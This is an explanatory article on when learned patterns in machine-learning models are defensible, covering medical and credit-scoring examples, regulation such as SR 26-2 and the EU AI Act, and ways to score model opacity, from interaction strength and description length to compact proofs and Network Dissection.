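Developers normally set aside a random part of their data and test the finished model on it. This does little to expose a pattern like the chest drain, because the X-rays they set aside come from the same hospital and show the same drains. For banks, the FDIC similarly does not treat a good score on set-aside data as a substitute for back-testing, which compares a model's forecasts with what happened in a period the developers did not use.

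Even small changes in conditions can hurt a model's performance. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a racing drone that learned to fly by trial and error and beat the Swiss champion by half a second. When the track changed slightly, human champions easily outperformed it.

The new data also have to come from a setting where pattern B could fail. A second hospital that takes its X-rays after inserting the drain would only confirm the pattern, so a better test would use patients who have not yet been treated. An inspector would need to check whether, among otherwise similar patients, those whose X-rays activate the drain unit still have collapsed lungs more often. The model's overall accuracy would not show this, because pattern A might keep it high even if pattern B fails.

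### Surviving a retraining

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied what happens when one training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on set-aside data but behave differently in use. They call this underspecification. One of their illustrations is the standard model of an epidemic, in which infected people pass on the disease at a rate $\beta$ and recover at a rate $\gamma$. Early on, almost everyone is still susceptible, so the number of infections grows as

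$$I(t) \approx I_0\, e^{(\beta - \gamma)t}$$

From early data, a modeller can therefore estimate the difference between the two rates, $\beta - \gamma$, and almost nothing else. For example, $\beta = 0.3$ and $\gamma = 0.1$ per day give the same growth of 0.2 per day as $\beta = 0.6$ and $\gamma = 0.4$, so both pairs fit the early weeks equally well. But they lead to very different peaks, and the modeller could not tell from the early data alone which to expect. The share of people infected at the peak is $1 - (1 + \ln R)/R$, where $R = \beta/\gamma$, which is 30% for the first pair and about 6% for the second.

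Training a neural network leaves far more undetermined than two rates. D'Amour and colleagues retrained image, language and medical models, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. The resulting models had nearly the same test scores but differed much more on stress tests, such as distorted photographs or eye scans from an unfamiliar type of camera. Fel and colleagues attribute the problem to the training signal, under which two features are equally good if they reduce the error equally.

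Software can therefore check how often a pattern recurs when the same model is retrained. Suppose an engineer trains the X-ray classifier 20 times and gets 20 equally accurate networks, 6 of which rely on pattern C. Then chance decided whether a patient's diagnosis would depend on pattern C, and the hospital would struggle to explain why it deployed one of those six. The check is difficult because the same pattern may sit in different units in different networks, so someone has to match the units by what they respond to.

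A pattern can be stable and still be hard to justify. All 20 networks would probably rely on the drain, since they all learned from the same archive. A good pattern can also disappear because the network found another good one, as with the Clock and Pizza networks. Instability shows that the data did not require the pattern, which is a reason to investigate further but does not prove the pattern wrong.

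### A cause, or at least a reason

A causal explanation is not enough to make a learned pattern defensible. Radiologists can explain why pattern A works, because a collapsed lung produces the visible edge. Pattern B also has a causal explanation, since a collapsed lung leads a doctor to insert a drain, but that explanation depends on an earlier diagnosis. The causal connection must exist when someone makes the decision.

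People can also find a plausible explanation for almost any correlation after they have seen it, so a reviewer's approval means more if the reviewer wrote down the expected direction of each effect beforehand. Under the FDIC text, validators compare a model with alternative theories and check that the judgements behind it fit published research, which at least brings in evidence from outside the model.

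Opacity makes a pattern hard to defend mainly because people can't compare the pattern with medical knowledge until they can describe it. An engineer can still measure how pattern C performs at a new hospital, or how often it reappears after retraining, without knowing what it is.

### Permission

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, quoted by Compliance Alliance, bars lenders from discriminating on the basis of race, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age and several other characteristics. But the Act lets lenders consider age in certain credit scoring systems, according to the official commentary of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). Whether a learned pattern is permissible therefore depends on how it is used. For example, a model may use a person's sex to estimate their risk of heart disease, but not to set their credit limit.

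Fel and colleagues give the example of a résumé-screening model, which may represent an applicant's gender internally so long as its score does not depend on gender. Checking this requires testing whether the score relies on that representation, for example by ablating it. Opaque patterns are harder to check, because a mixture that nobody can name could be a proxy for a forbidden characteristic.

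### Four cases

Opacity and defensibility can combine in four ways, and real examples exist for each:

| | Defensible | Indefensible or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear** | A bedside rule for ankle X-rays | "Asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia" |
| **Opaque** | Screening for a weak heart from an ECG | Faint patterns in photographs that people cannot see |

The asthma rule comes from a US project of the mid-1990s, which *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana and colleagues, 2015) describes. The researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest at home. A neural network ranked the patients best, with an AUC of 0.86 (guessing scores 0.5), compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. But a rule-learning program trained on the same data produced the rule that asthma lowers the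 risk of death.

The rule that pneumonia patients with asthma are less likely to die was true of the data. Hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Suppose that 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 15% would die without it, compared with 11% of other patients. The data would show only the 5% death rate for asthmatic patients, but if a hospital used the rule to send them home, 15% would die.

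This case is awkward because the rule has much in its favor. It would hold at any hospital with the same practices, Caruana and colleagues found it again with a newer kind of model, and doctors can explain it completely. But it is indefensible for triage, because triage decisions based on it would take away the care that made it true. The original researchers decided against using the neural network on patients because it might have learned this rule along with others that nobody could see.

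The faint patterns in photographs are the subject of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas and colleagues, 2019). Take a task with two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and let a feature $f$ turn an image $x$ into a number. The feature is useful if $y f(x)$ is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even after an adversary makes the worst possible tiny change $\delta$ to each image:

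$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

Non-robust features are useful but stop being useful under such changes. To show that networks learn them, Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs very slightly so that a trained network misclassified them, for example taking a dog for a cat, and then labelled each photograph with the network's wrong answer. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled. A new network trained on it still classified 63% of ordinary test photographs correctly, in a ten-class task where guessing gets 10%.

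The patterns do predict something, but that does not settle whether anyone should rely on them. The test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, so success on them is weak evidence that the patterns hold in the wider world. In a published discussion of the paper, Gabriel Goh found that some ordinary, robust information had leaked into the version of the experiment with randomly chosen wrong labels, and Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that carry no useful features. The philosopher Cameron Buckner suggested in 2020 that some of these patterns may be artefacts, which researchers could learn either to filter out or to exploit. A person sorting holiday photographs might not care whether a model relies on such patterns, but a bank that reads cheques automatically would, because somebody has a motive to make the tiny changes that fool the model.

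The ECG example has a much better record. Attia and colleagues (2019) trained a network to detect weak pumping by the heart's left ventricle from an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors normally need an ultrasound scan to see this. The network scored 0.93 on the ranking scale in 52,870 patients who were not in the training data. Yao and colleagues (2021) then ran a randomized trial with 120 primary-care teams and 22,641 adults. Teams that received the network's results newly diagnosed the condition in 2.1% of patients, against 1.6% for the other teams. The trial counted diagnoses and did not show that patients lived longer. Still, these results strongly support using the network to decide who gets an ultrasound, even though nobody fully understands what it detects.

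The Ottawa ankle rules are an example of a plain, sound learned pattern. In 1992 Stiell and colleagues recorded 32 clinical findings in 750 patients with ankle injuries and looked for the few that predicted a fracture, partly by growing decision trees. Under the resulting rules, a patient with pain near the ankle bones gets an ankle X-ray only if certain points on the bone are tender or the patient cannot take four steps. The first version also included everyone aged 55 or over, but the researchers dropped this criterion after further testing. In 2003 Bachmann and colleagues pooled 27 studies and found that the rules caught almost all fractures and could prevent 30–40% of unnecessary X-rays.

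### Is a good track record enough?

Philosophers disagree about systems like the ECG network. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma, in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), and Alex London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), defend the view that a proven record can justify trust in an opaque system. Put together, their case runs roughly as follows:

1. A person may believe a result if the process behind it reliably gives correct results.
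2. People can establish this reliability without following the process step by step.
3. Medicine already accepts treatments on this basis.
4. Insisting on explanations would deny some patients the more accurate tool.

Durán and Jongsma call their view computational reliabilism. The evidence they accept includes validation, robustness tests, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. London cites precedents from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still do not know for certain how lithium stabilizes mood. He adds that medical theories about mechanisms have often been wrong, so a good trial may be better evidence than an explanation that satisfies a doctor.

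The asthma rule casts doubt on the idea that outsiders can establish a model's reliability without looking inside it. The neural network had an excellent record of predicting deaths under existing care, but the hospital wanted to change that care. Testing the model on the triage decision itself would have addressed this gap, but the trial would have found the problem by sending asthmatic patients home, whereas reading the rule revealed it without putting anyone at risk.

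The comparison with drugs is also imperfect, because aspirin stays the same from year to year, while a hospital may retrain its model or replace its scanners. The track record then describes a system the hospital no longer has. This is a stronger argument for continued monitoring than against track records.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues that models simple enough to inspect often perform as well as opaque ones, so choosing them usually does not reduce accuracy. She adds that explanations produced afterwards for an opaque model cannot be completely faithful to it, and that people find it hard to combine an opaque score with facts the model never received. Mistyped inputs can also go unnoticed. Her claim about accuracy is most convincing for tables of meaningful variables, such as age or number of previous arrests,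 and less so for raw signals such as ECGs.

Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people subject to an institution's decisions have a strong interest in being able to plan around its rules and contest how it treats them. Because they can do neither without an explanation, she concludes that institutions owe them one unless providing it is too burdensome. This argument applies even if the opaque model never makes a mistake. Someone who loses a job opportunity because of pattern C still doesn't know what to change or dispute.

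If the reason an institution gives an applicant did not affect the score, the applicant may spend a year improving the wrong thing. This is a problem even if the institution can explain its general rules and appeals process without understanding every pattern in its model, and even if human interviewers often give poor reasons too.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because Durán and Jongsma accept that a trustworthy result alone does not justify acting on it. Much then depends on whether mistakes are discovered. If the ECG network raises a false alarm, the ultrasound corrects it. A lender that wrongly refuses an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid, so its record omits the errors that matter to the people it turned away. A track record therefore deserves much more weight in the ECG case than in the lending case.

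### What regulators require

US bank regulators have asked for both kinds of evidence since 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually known as SR 11-7. The FDIC adopted it in 2017. Banks were to evaluate a model's conceptual soundness, monitor it in use, compare its outputs with real outcomes, and review it at least once a year.

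On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced that text with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The agencies kept conceptual soundness and outcomes analysis, but they now accept that checking a model's theory may be impractical for some models, and they name interpretability measures and comparison with other models as alternatives. A bank could therefore offer opacity scores as part of its evidence, although the agencies do not define such measures or set a passing score.

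The revision also has little force. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies say they will not criticize a bank for failing to follow it, though they may still act against legal violations or unsafe practices that result from poor model management. They expect it to matter mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they exclude generative and agentic AI from its scope. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the change, also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on credit scoring models.

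In November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework, mainly for the generative and agentic systems that the April text leaves out. OCC (2026) calls these technologies "Super Intelligence", the term US agencies now use for artificial intelligence. The framework creates no new enforceable requirements. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the framework's sample method for rating risk includes explainability, meaning whether someone can trace an output to a rationale good enough for legal duties such as adverse-action notices.

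Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific principal reasons in an adverse-action notice. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the limits of this duty. The lender cannot just say that the applicant missed the qualifying score, but it can give a reason such as "length of residence" without explaining how or why that factor counted against them.

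The CFPB's commentary describes one way to find the reasons for denying credit. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. Suppose those people average 40 points for income, 30 for length of residence and 25 for payment history, and the applicant has 38, 12 and 20. The shortfalls are 2, 18 and 5, so length of residence comes first. This is easy when a model adds up points. In a neural network the factors interact and have no separate points, so the lender has to estimate their contributions using attribution methods, which can be wrong. The reasons must still "relate to and accurately describe" the factors the lender used.

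The CFPB issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 on notices for decisions by complex algorithms and on the use of sample forms. It withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The withdrawal did not end the duty to give reasons, which comes from the Act and Regulation B.

The EU's AI Act goes further in one respect. Article 13 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the organizations using them can interpret the output. Article 86 gives a person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers most of the uses in Annex III, including credit scoring and emergency triage, but not ordinary diagnostic imaging.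 Under Article 86, a hospital could owe patients an explanation if it used the asthma rule for emergency triage, but not if it used the X-ray classifier for routine diagnosis.

The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties but depends on the same high-risk classification, so lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether anyone can use it before December 2027.

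EU data protection law provides a right to an explanation of some fully automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that a customer who had lost a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but showing how far different personal data would have changed the result might be.

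## Scoring opacity from the form of a model

Some interpretability measures that a bank could offer its regulator depend only on the model's form, such as how many parts it has, how the parts combine, and how long a full statement of the model would be. These measures are the easiest to automate, and they need no description of what a pattern means.

### Counting parts

The oldest way to score a model's opacity from its form is to count parts of its structure. *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2019) lists the usual counts, including the non-zero weights in a linear model, the rules in a rule-based model and the depth of a decision tree. The number of leaves is another common choice for trees.

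A tree can also be scored by its average path length, the average number of questions needed to reach a decision. If a share $p_\ell$ of inputs reaches leaf $\ell$ after $d_\ell$ questions, the average is $\sum_\ell p_\ell d_\ell$. For example, in a balanced tree with eight leaves, every applicant answers three questions. A chain with eight leaves has seven questions. Suppose half of the remaining applicants get their decision at each of the first six, and the rest get theirs at the seventh. The average is then just under two questions, although a few applicants answer all seven. The two trees have the same number of leaves, but the balanced tree is shallower and the chain has the shorter average path.

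Counts have no common unit across types of model, so eight leaves can't be compared with eight weights. Counts are also easy to game. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) points out that a network could in principle store an entire body of text in the digits of a single weight. That network would score as very simple on a count of non-zero weights.

### Three measures for any model

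Molnar and colleagues wanted measures that work on any model, even one they can only query from outside. They split the prediction into an average, a separate contribution from each input feature, and whatever is left over:

$$f(x) = f_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \text{interactions}$$

The contribution $f_j$ is the main effect of feature $j$. To estimate it, they use a method called accumulated local effects (ALE):

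1. Divide the feature's range into short intervals.
2. For each case in an interval, move the feature from the bottom of the interval to the top, leave the case's other features alone, and record how much the prediction changes.
3. Average the changes within each interval, add the averages up along the range, and shift the resulting curve so that its mean is zero.

The first of the three measures is the number of features the model uses. The software takes a sample of cases, replaces one feature's value with a value from another case, and counts the feature as used if any prediction changes. Molnar and colleagues checked this method on decision trees for house prices. With 10 sampled cases the count was off by 0.28 features on average, and with 500 it was always right.

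Interaction strength is the share of the variation in the predictions that the main effects fail to reproduce:

$$\text{IAS} = \frac{\sum_i \big(f(x_i) - f_0 - \sum_j f_j(x_{ij})\big)^2}{\sum_i \big(f(x_i) - f_0\big)^2}$$

The interaction score is zero for an additive model, in which each feature's contribution does not depend on the values of the other features. Combining all interactions into one number avoids calculating a full breakdown, which has $2^{20}$ components, over a million, for a model with 20 features. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) suggests limiting the breakdown to main effects and selected pairwise interactions.

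Main effect complexity measures how complicated each feature's main effect curve is. The software approximates each curve with straight segments, adding segments until they explain 95% of the curve's variance or reach a set limit. It then counts the intercepts and slopes needed, leaving out the first intercept. A straight line scores 1 and a V shape scores 3. The model's score is the average over its features, with more weight given to features with larger effects.

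### Two small credit-scoring models

Two invented models show how these measures can disagree. Suppose every yes-or-no fact is true of half the applicants and all inputs are independent of each other.

The additive model gives 30 points for a high income, takes away 50 for a missed payment in the past year, and gives 20 for an account more than five years old. It also gives points for the share of the credit limit in use. These rise steadily from 0 at no use to 60 at half the limit, then fall back to 0 at the full limit. Applicants are spread evenly over this range of credit use.

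The interacting model uses only income and missed payments. Anyone who missed a payment scores 580. Everyone else scores 660 with a high income and 600 without one.

In the interacting model, a high income is worth 60 points to people with no missed payment and nothing to the others, so its main effect is 30 points. A missed payment costs 80 points with a high income and 20 without, so its main effect is 50. The average score is 605. Adding the main effects to it gives the wrong score for everybody:

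| Applicant | Actual score | Main effects only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, no missed payment | 660 | 645 | +15 |
| Low income, no missed payment | 600 | 615 | −15 |
| High income, missed payment | 580 | 595 | −15 |
| Low income, missed payment | 580 | 565 | +15 |

The average squared difference is 225 and the variance of the actual scores is 1,075, so the interaction strength is $225/1075 \approx 0.21$.

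The additive model's main effects have variances of 225 (income), 625 (missed payments), 100 (account age) and 300 (credit use). The first three need one coefficient each, and credit use needs three because its curve rises and then falls. Main effect complexity is therefore $(950 \times 1 + 300 \times 3)/1250 = 1.48$.

| Measure | Additive model | Interacting model |
|---|---|---|
| Features used | 4 | 2 |
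| Interaction strength | 0 | 0.21 |
| Main effect complexity | 1.48 | 1 |

The additive model is simpler by interaction strength, but the interacting model is simpler by the other two measures. Most people would probably find the interacting model easier to understand, because it is a tree with three leaves and an average path of 1.5 questions, which a bank clerk could memorise. Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that their measures ignore a model's structure, so short trees can score badly. On a superconductor dataset, a tree only two questions deep had an interaction strength of 0.22, almost the same as the 0.25 of a random forest, which combines many trees.

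The score also depends on who applies. If only 10% of applicants had missed a payment, the interacting model's interaction strength would fall from 0.21 to 0.08 without any change to the model. When features are correlated, interaction strength can also depend on which estimate of the main effects the analyst subtracts. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (2016) discusses a case with two correlated, strongly interacting features in which one standard method finds no main effect and ALE finds a curved one. In that case, it is unclear whether either main effect means much.

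These measures are most useful for comparing models of similar accuracy on the same data. On an abalone dataset, Molnar and colleagues found that a support vector machine and a random forest had the same error but interaction strengths of 0.12 and 0.30, respectively. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) used a different measure, the average degree of interaction between variables, and also found that some classifiers seem to have more interaction than they need for competitive accuracy.

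### Description length

A count of leaves and an interaction strength have different units, but it is possible to express the size of any model in bits. The minimum description length principle prefers the model $M$ that gives the shortest total description of some data $D$:

$$L(M) + L(D \mid M)$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to state the model. The second is the number needed to correct its errors.

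Suppose someone wants to send a colleague a lender's decisions on 1,024 applicants, whose files the colleague already has. Sending one bit for each decision takes 1,024 bits. A rough rule might take 30 bits and get 20 applicants wrong. Identifying each of these exceptions takes 10 bits, since $2^{10} = 1024$, so the total is 230 bits. A more careful 90-bit rule with 5 exceptions takes 140 bits in total, and an exact rule might take 200. The careful rule therefore gives the shortest description. The trick of hiding a body of text in one weight no longer works, because every digit of the weight adds to the description's length.

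For an opacity score, the data to describe are the model's behaviour. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) add the length of an explanation to the number of bits needed to make it match the model. They set a minimum standard of accuracy and then look for the shortest explanation that meets it, because if they only minimised the total, a very short explanation could make up for being wrong. They also accept that the length depends on the reader, since a loan officer needs only the words "debt-to-income ratio" and somebody else needs the definition as well.

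Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied the idea to sparse autoencoders. If $k$ of the $D$ features in a dictionary are active and each activation takes $B$ bits, one input takes at most about

$$k\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits, because the sender has to say which features are active and how strongly. For an SAE on the language model GPT-2, with 65 of 25,000 features active and 7 bits for each, this comes to 1,405 bits per token (a word or part of a word). Sending the model's 768 raw activations at the same precision takes 5,376. The comparison somewhat favours the SAE, which reproduces only 93% of the variance.

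At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one feature for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that only one feature is ever active. Ayonrinde and colleagues give the description length as 13,993 bits, but their formula gives about 2,006: 7 for the feature's strength and 1,999 to identify it. The corrected figure still supports their conclusion that the sparsest dictionary does not give the shortest description, even without counting the bits needed to send such an enormous dictionary.

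The same thing happens on a small scale when features split. Suppose features A and B are independent and each is present half the time. A dictionary containing just A and B has one active feature on average and takes 2 bits per input. Replacing them with three features, "A alone", "B alone" and "both", each present a quarter of the time, lowers the average number of active features to 0.75, but encoding the three separately takes 2.43 bits. The split therefore improves the sparsity score, but it shortens the description only if A and B usually occur together. On images of handwritten digits, Ayonrinde and colleagues found that the shortest descriptions used pen strokes, while sparser dictionaries stored nearly whole digits.

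A short description can still be unreadable, as a compressed file is. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require that a person be able to understand each feature separately and combine the explanations afterwards. Another question is what to describe. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) presents a method that seeks short descriptions of the weights that matter for each input. The paper treats the length of these descriptions as a proxy for the length of the computation itself, and says that finding a general measure of how simple a component's computation is remains an open problem.

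### How hard it is to answer a question about a prediction

Another way to compare models is by how much work it takes to explain a single decision. Suppose the lender with the interacting model approves scores above 620, so only people with a high income and no missed payment get a loan. For an applicant with a low income and a missed payment, the smallest change that would reverse the refusal is to have both a high income and no missed payment. The smallest set of facts that guarantees the refusal, whatever else is true, needs only one fact, such as the missed payment.

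With two inputs, anybody can check every case. With 100 yes-or-no inputs there are about $10^{30}$ possible applicants, so software has to exploit the model's structure. Barceló, Monet and colleagues worked out when this is possible in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020). In the table below, "fast" means the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means no method is fast on every case, unless widely believed conjectures such as P ≠ NP are false.

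| Question about a decision | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses it? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees it? | Hard | Fast | Harder still |
| Does this particular set of facts guarantee it? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| How many possible applicants with these facts would the model approve? | Fast | Hard | Hard |

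For a tree, software can find the smallest change that reverses a decision by working up from the leaves. It scores a leaf 0 if the leaf reverses the decision and infinity if it does not. Each question's score is then the smaller of the score of the branch the applicant takes and one plus the score of the other branch. The score at the top of the tree is the size of the smallest change. In a neural network, one change can alter the effect of all the others, and no comparable shortcut is known.

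These results support the common belief that trees and linear models are easier to interpret than neural networks, but they do not rank trees against linear models. They also describe the worst case for a whole family of models, so a single model can be much easier to analyse. For example, a network with ten yes-or-no inputs has only 1,024 cases, which a computer can check instantly. A model that a computer can analyse quickly may still be too long for a person to read, such as a linear model with 10,000 weights.

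Recent work looks for the source of the difficulty within simpler model families. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) finds that explanations stay tractable for combinations of a few trees, but not for combinations of a few linear models. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) analyzes trees, rule sets, rule lists and their combinations in finer detail, on the grounds that such analysis determines which explanation methods can scale to real systems. *ExplAIner* (2026) proposes a language for explanation queries, in which checking a proposed answer can be fast but finding one is very hard, even for trees.

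The size of the smallest set of facts behind a decision would be an appealing opacity score because it is the length of the shortest complete reason. But software cannot always compute it quickly, even for a single decision tree, so a scan of large models would have to approximate it.

### Compact proofs

Any network can be explained by a record of every calculation it performs on an input, which *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) calls a straightforward explanation. This record is accurate but rarely illuminating. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measure how much better an explanation is than this record. They use the explanation to prove that the model reaches a certain accuracy, then measure the proof's length.

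"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The simplest way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on all $64^4$ inputs, about 17 million. This gives the exact accuracy, which averages 99.92% across the models.

The researchers then worked out how the models do it. A transformer gives each input a weight, called attention, before combining them. These models give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and copy whatever gets the most attention. The researchers also proved that a model which is right on certain simpler sequences, with at most three different numbers, must be right on the others too. This lets a proof skip most of the inputs. The table gives the number of arithmetic operations, which stands in for the length of the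 proof:

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | About $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | About $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Use the full account of attention and copying | About $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

The guarantees get weaker because a proof must use the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out, which also makes the method a test of understanding. Without one technique that relies on knowing which parts of the model barely vary, the last proof is about as long but guarantees only 34.9% accuracy. If two proofs guarantee the same accuracy, the shorter one reflects more understanding.

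Small errors in approximating the model's parts are the main obstacle. In practice these errors mostly don't build up, but the proof has to assume that they do unless the researchers can explain why they don't. Gross and colleagues found that this assumption could make a guarantee worthless even when the actual errors were small.

They also had to devise their proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to generate a proof from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes many layers with one shared set of features. The resulting guarantees are informative for single layers but still too weak to be informative for a whole model. Part of the error arises when several features affect the same neuron at once, and the size of this part measures interaction inside the network. In a language model trained on simple stories, the largest feature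 at a neuron made up only 30% of the total on average. Penalizing this interaction when training the crosscoder raised the share to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy.

Proof length depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof as well as on the model, so a long proof may only mean that nobody has found a shorter one. Description length has the same weakness, because no general procedure can find the shortest possible description of a model.

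### A short formula with unreadable inputs

The main objection to all these scores is that they don't measure whether people can understand the inputs. Suppose the lender keeps the interacting model but replaces income and missed payments with two yes-or-no outputs of a neural network that reads bank statements, and nobody knows what the outputs mean. The model still has two features and three leaves, and if each output is "yes" as often as the fact it replaced was true, the interaction strength is still 0.21. The smallest change that would reverse a refusal is just as easy to find, but the applicant cannot act on it.

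One remedy is to score the whole system from the raw data onwards. If the network that produces the two outputs has a million weights of 8 bits each, a full description grows by 8 million bits, so the short formula no longer makes the system look simple. Another is to limit which inputs an explanation may use. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021), a survey, describes a score between 0 and 1 based on the number of "cognitive chunks", or separate pieces of information, in the inputs and outputs. Someone still has to decide what counts as a chunk. Gauderis and colleagues also require explanations in terms that people can interpret, but they automate the scoring by measuring the model's structure, so nobody has to judge whether the terms are clear.

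Scoring from the raw data works better for bank statements than for images. In the invented X-ray classifier, both the chest drain (pattern B) and the nameless mixture of image qualities (pattern C) would need very long descriptions in terms of pixels. Radiologists recognise a drain at a glance, but the length of its description would not show that.

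## Scoring single units against known concepts and human judgement

A scan can also look for units that respond to things people recognise, such as chest drains. It can compare each unit with a list of labelled concepts or test whether people can predict when the unit will be active.

### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) began this line of work with the first approach. Its dataset, Broden, combines several image collections and has labels for more than a thousand concepts, such as lamps, legs, wood and the colour black. Most labels apply to individual pixels, so Broden records which part of a picture is the lamp, but labels for scenes and textures cover the whole image.

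The method works on convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. Each filter is one unit, and its activations form a map of where in the image it responds. For every unit, the software goes through four steps:

1. Run all the images through the network and find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the image and keep the regions above the threshold.
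3. For each concept, count the pixels where the unit's regions and the concept's regions overlap, and divide by the number of pixels that belong to either.
4. Give the unit the label of the best-matching concept, provided the score is above 0.04.

If $M$ stands for the unit's region in an image and $L$ for the concept's region, the score in step 3 is the intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum |M \cap L|}{\sum |M \cup L|}$$

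Suppose the hospital with the invented X-ray classifier has 1,000 images of 10,000 pixels each, and somebody has outlined every drain. The unit's regions cover 0.5% of the 10 million pixels, or 50,000. The drains cover 30,000 pixels, and 16,000 of these lie inside the unit's regions. The score is $16{,}000/(50{,}000 + 30{,}000 - 16{,}000) = 0.25$, so the unit counts as a drain detector. If the lung edge covers 40,000 pixels and overlaps the unit's regions in 2,000, the unit's score for the lung edge is only about 0.02.

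The fixed threshold is a problem for large concepts. Suppose pattern C is the look of one scanner, which took half of the X-rays. The label "this scanner" then covers 5 million pixels. Even if all of the unit's 50,000 pixels fall in the right images, the score is only 0.01, so a perfect scanner detector misses the cut-off. Bau and colleagues found that changing the cut-off altered the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks, which supports using the score to compare networks more than to judge a particular unit.

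Raters checked the labels by looking at 15 images for each unit of the AlexNet network, with the most active regions highlighted, and judging whether the label described most of those regions. The check included only units for which raters had already agreed with a human-written description. A second group of raters judged the human-written descriptions in the same way.

| Layer | Units in the check | Network Dissection labels rated descriptive | Human descriptions rated descriptive |
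|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 37% | 82% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 56% | 76% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 54% | 83% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 59% | 82% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 71% | 91% |

The 71% for the last layer means that about 138 of its 256 units have confirmed labels. The 37% for the first layer means about 21 of 96 do, and Bau and colleagues attribute this lower figure to Broden's limited range of colours and textures. Some disagreements are over how to describe a pattern. For example, the software labelled one unit "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines".

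Another experiment replaced the 256 units of the last layer with random mixtures of all 256. A matching adjustment to the next layer can undo the mixing, so the network's predictions need not change. But the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Two networks can therefore behave identically and get very different scores, so accuracy cannot replace a measure of this kind.

The main limitation is the concept list. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit scores badly if it matches a concept that people understand but Broden lacks. Broden covers everyday scenes and objects, so a hospital would still have to list the patterns it suspected, such as drains or lung edges, and outline them in images.

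### Testing whether people can predict a unit

A behavioural test can score a unit without a concept list. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) uses a design that Borowski and colleagues introduced. Participants see nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least. They then see two new images, one of each kind, and choose the one that activates the unit strongly. The unit's score is the share of correct answers, and guessing gives 50%.

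The study tested whether larger vision models have more interpretable units. It covered 767 units from nine models, ranging in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to a newer network with 89 million. Some models were trained on about 1 million images and others on 400 million. About 30 people judged each unit, and 76,000 answers passed the quality checks.

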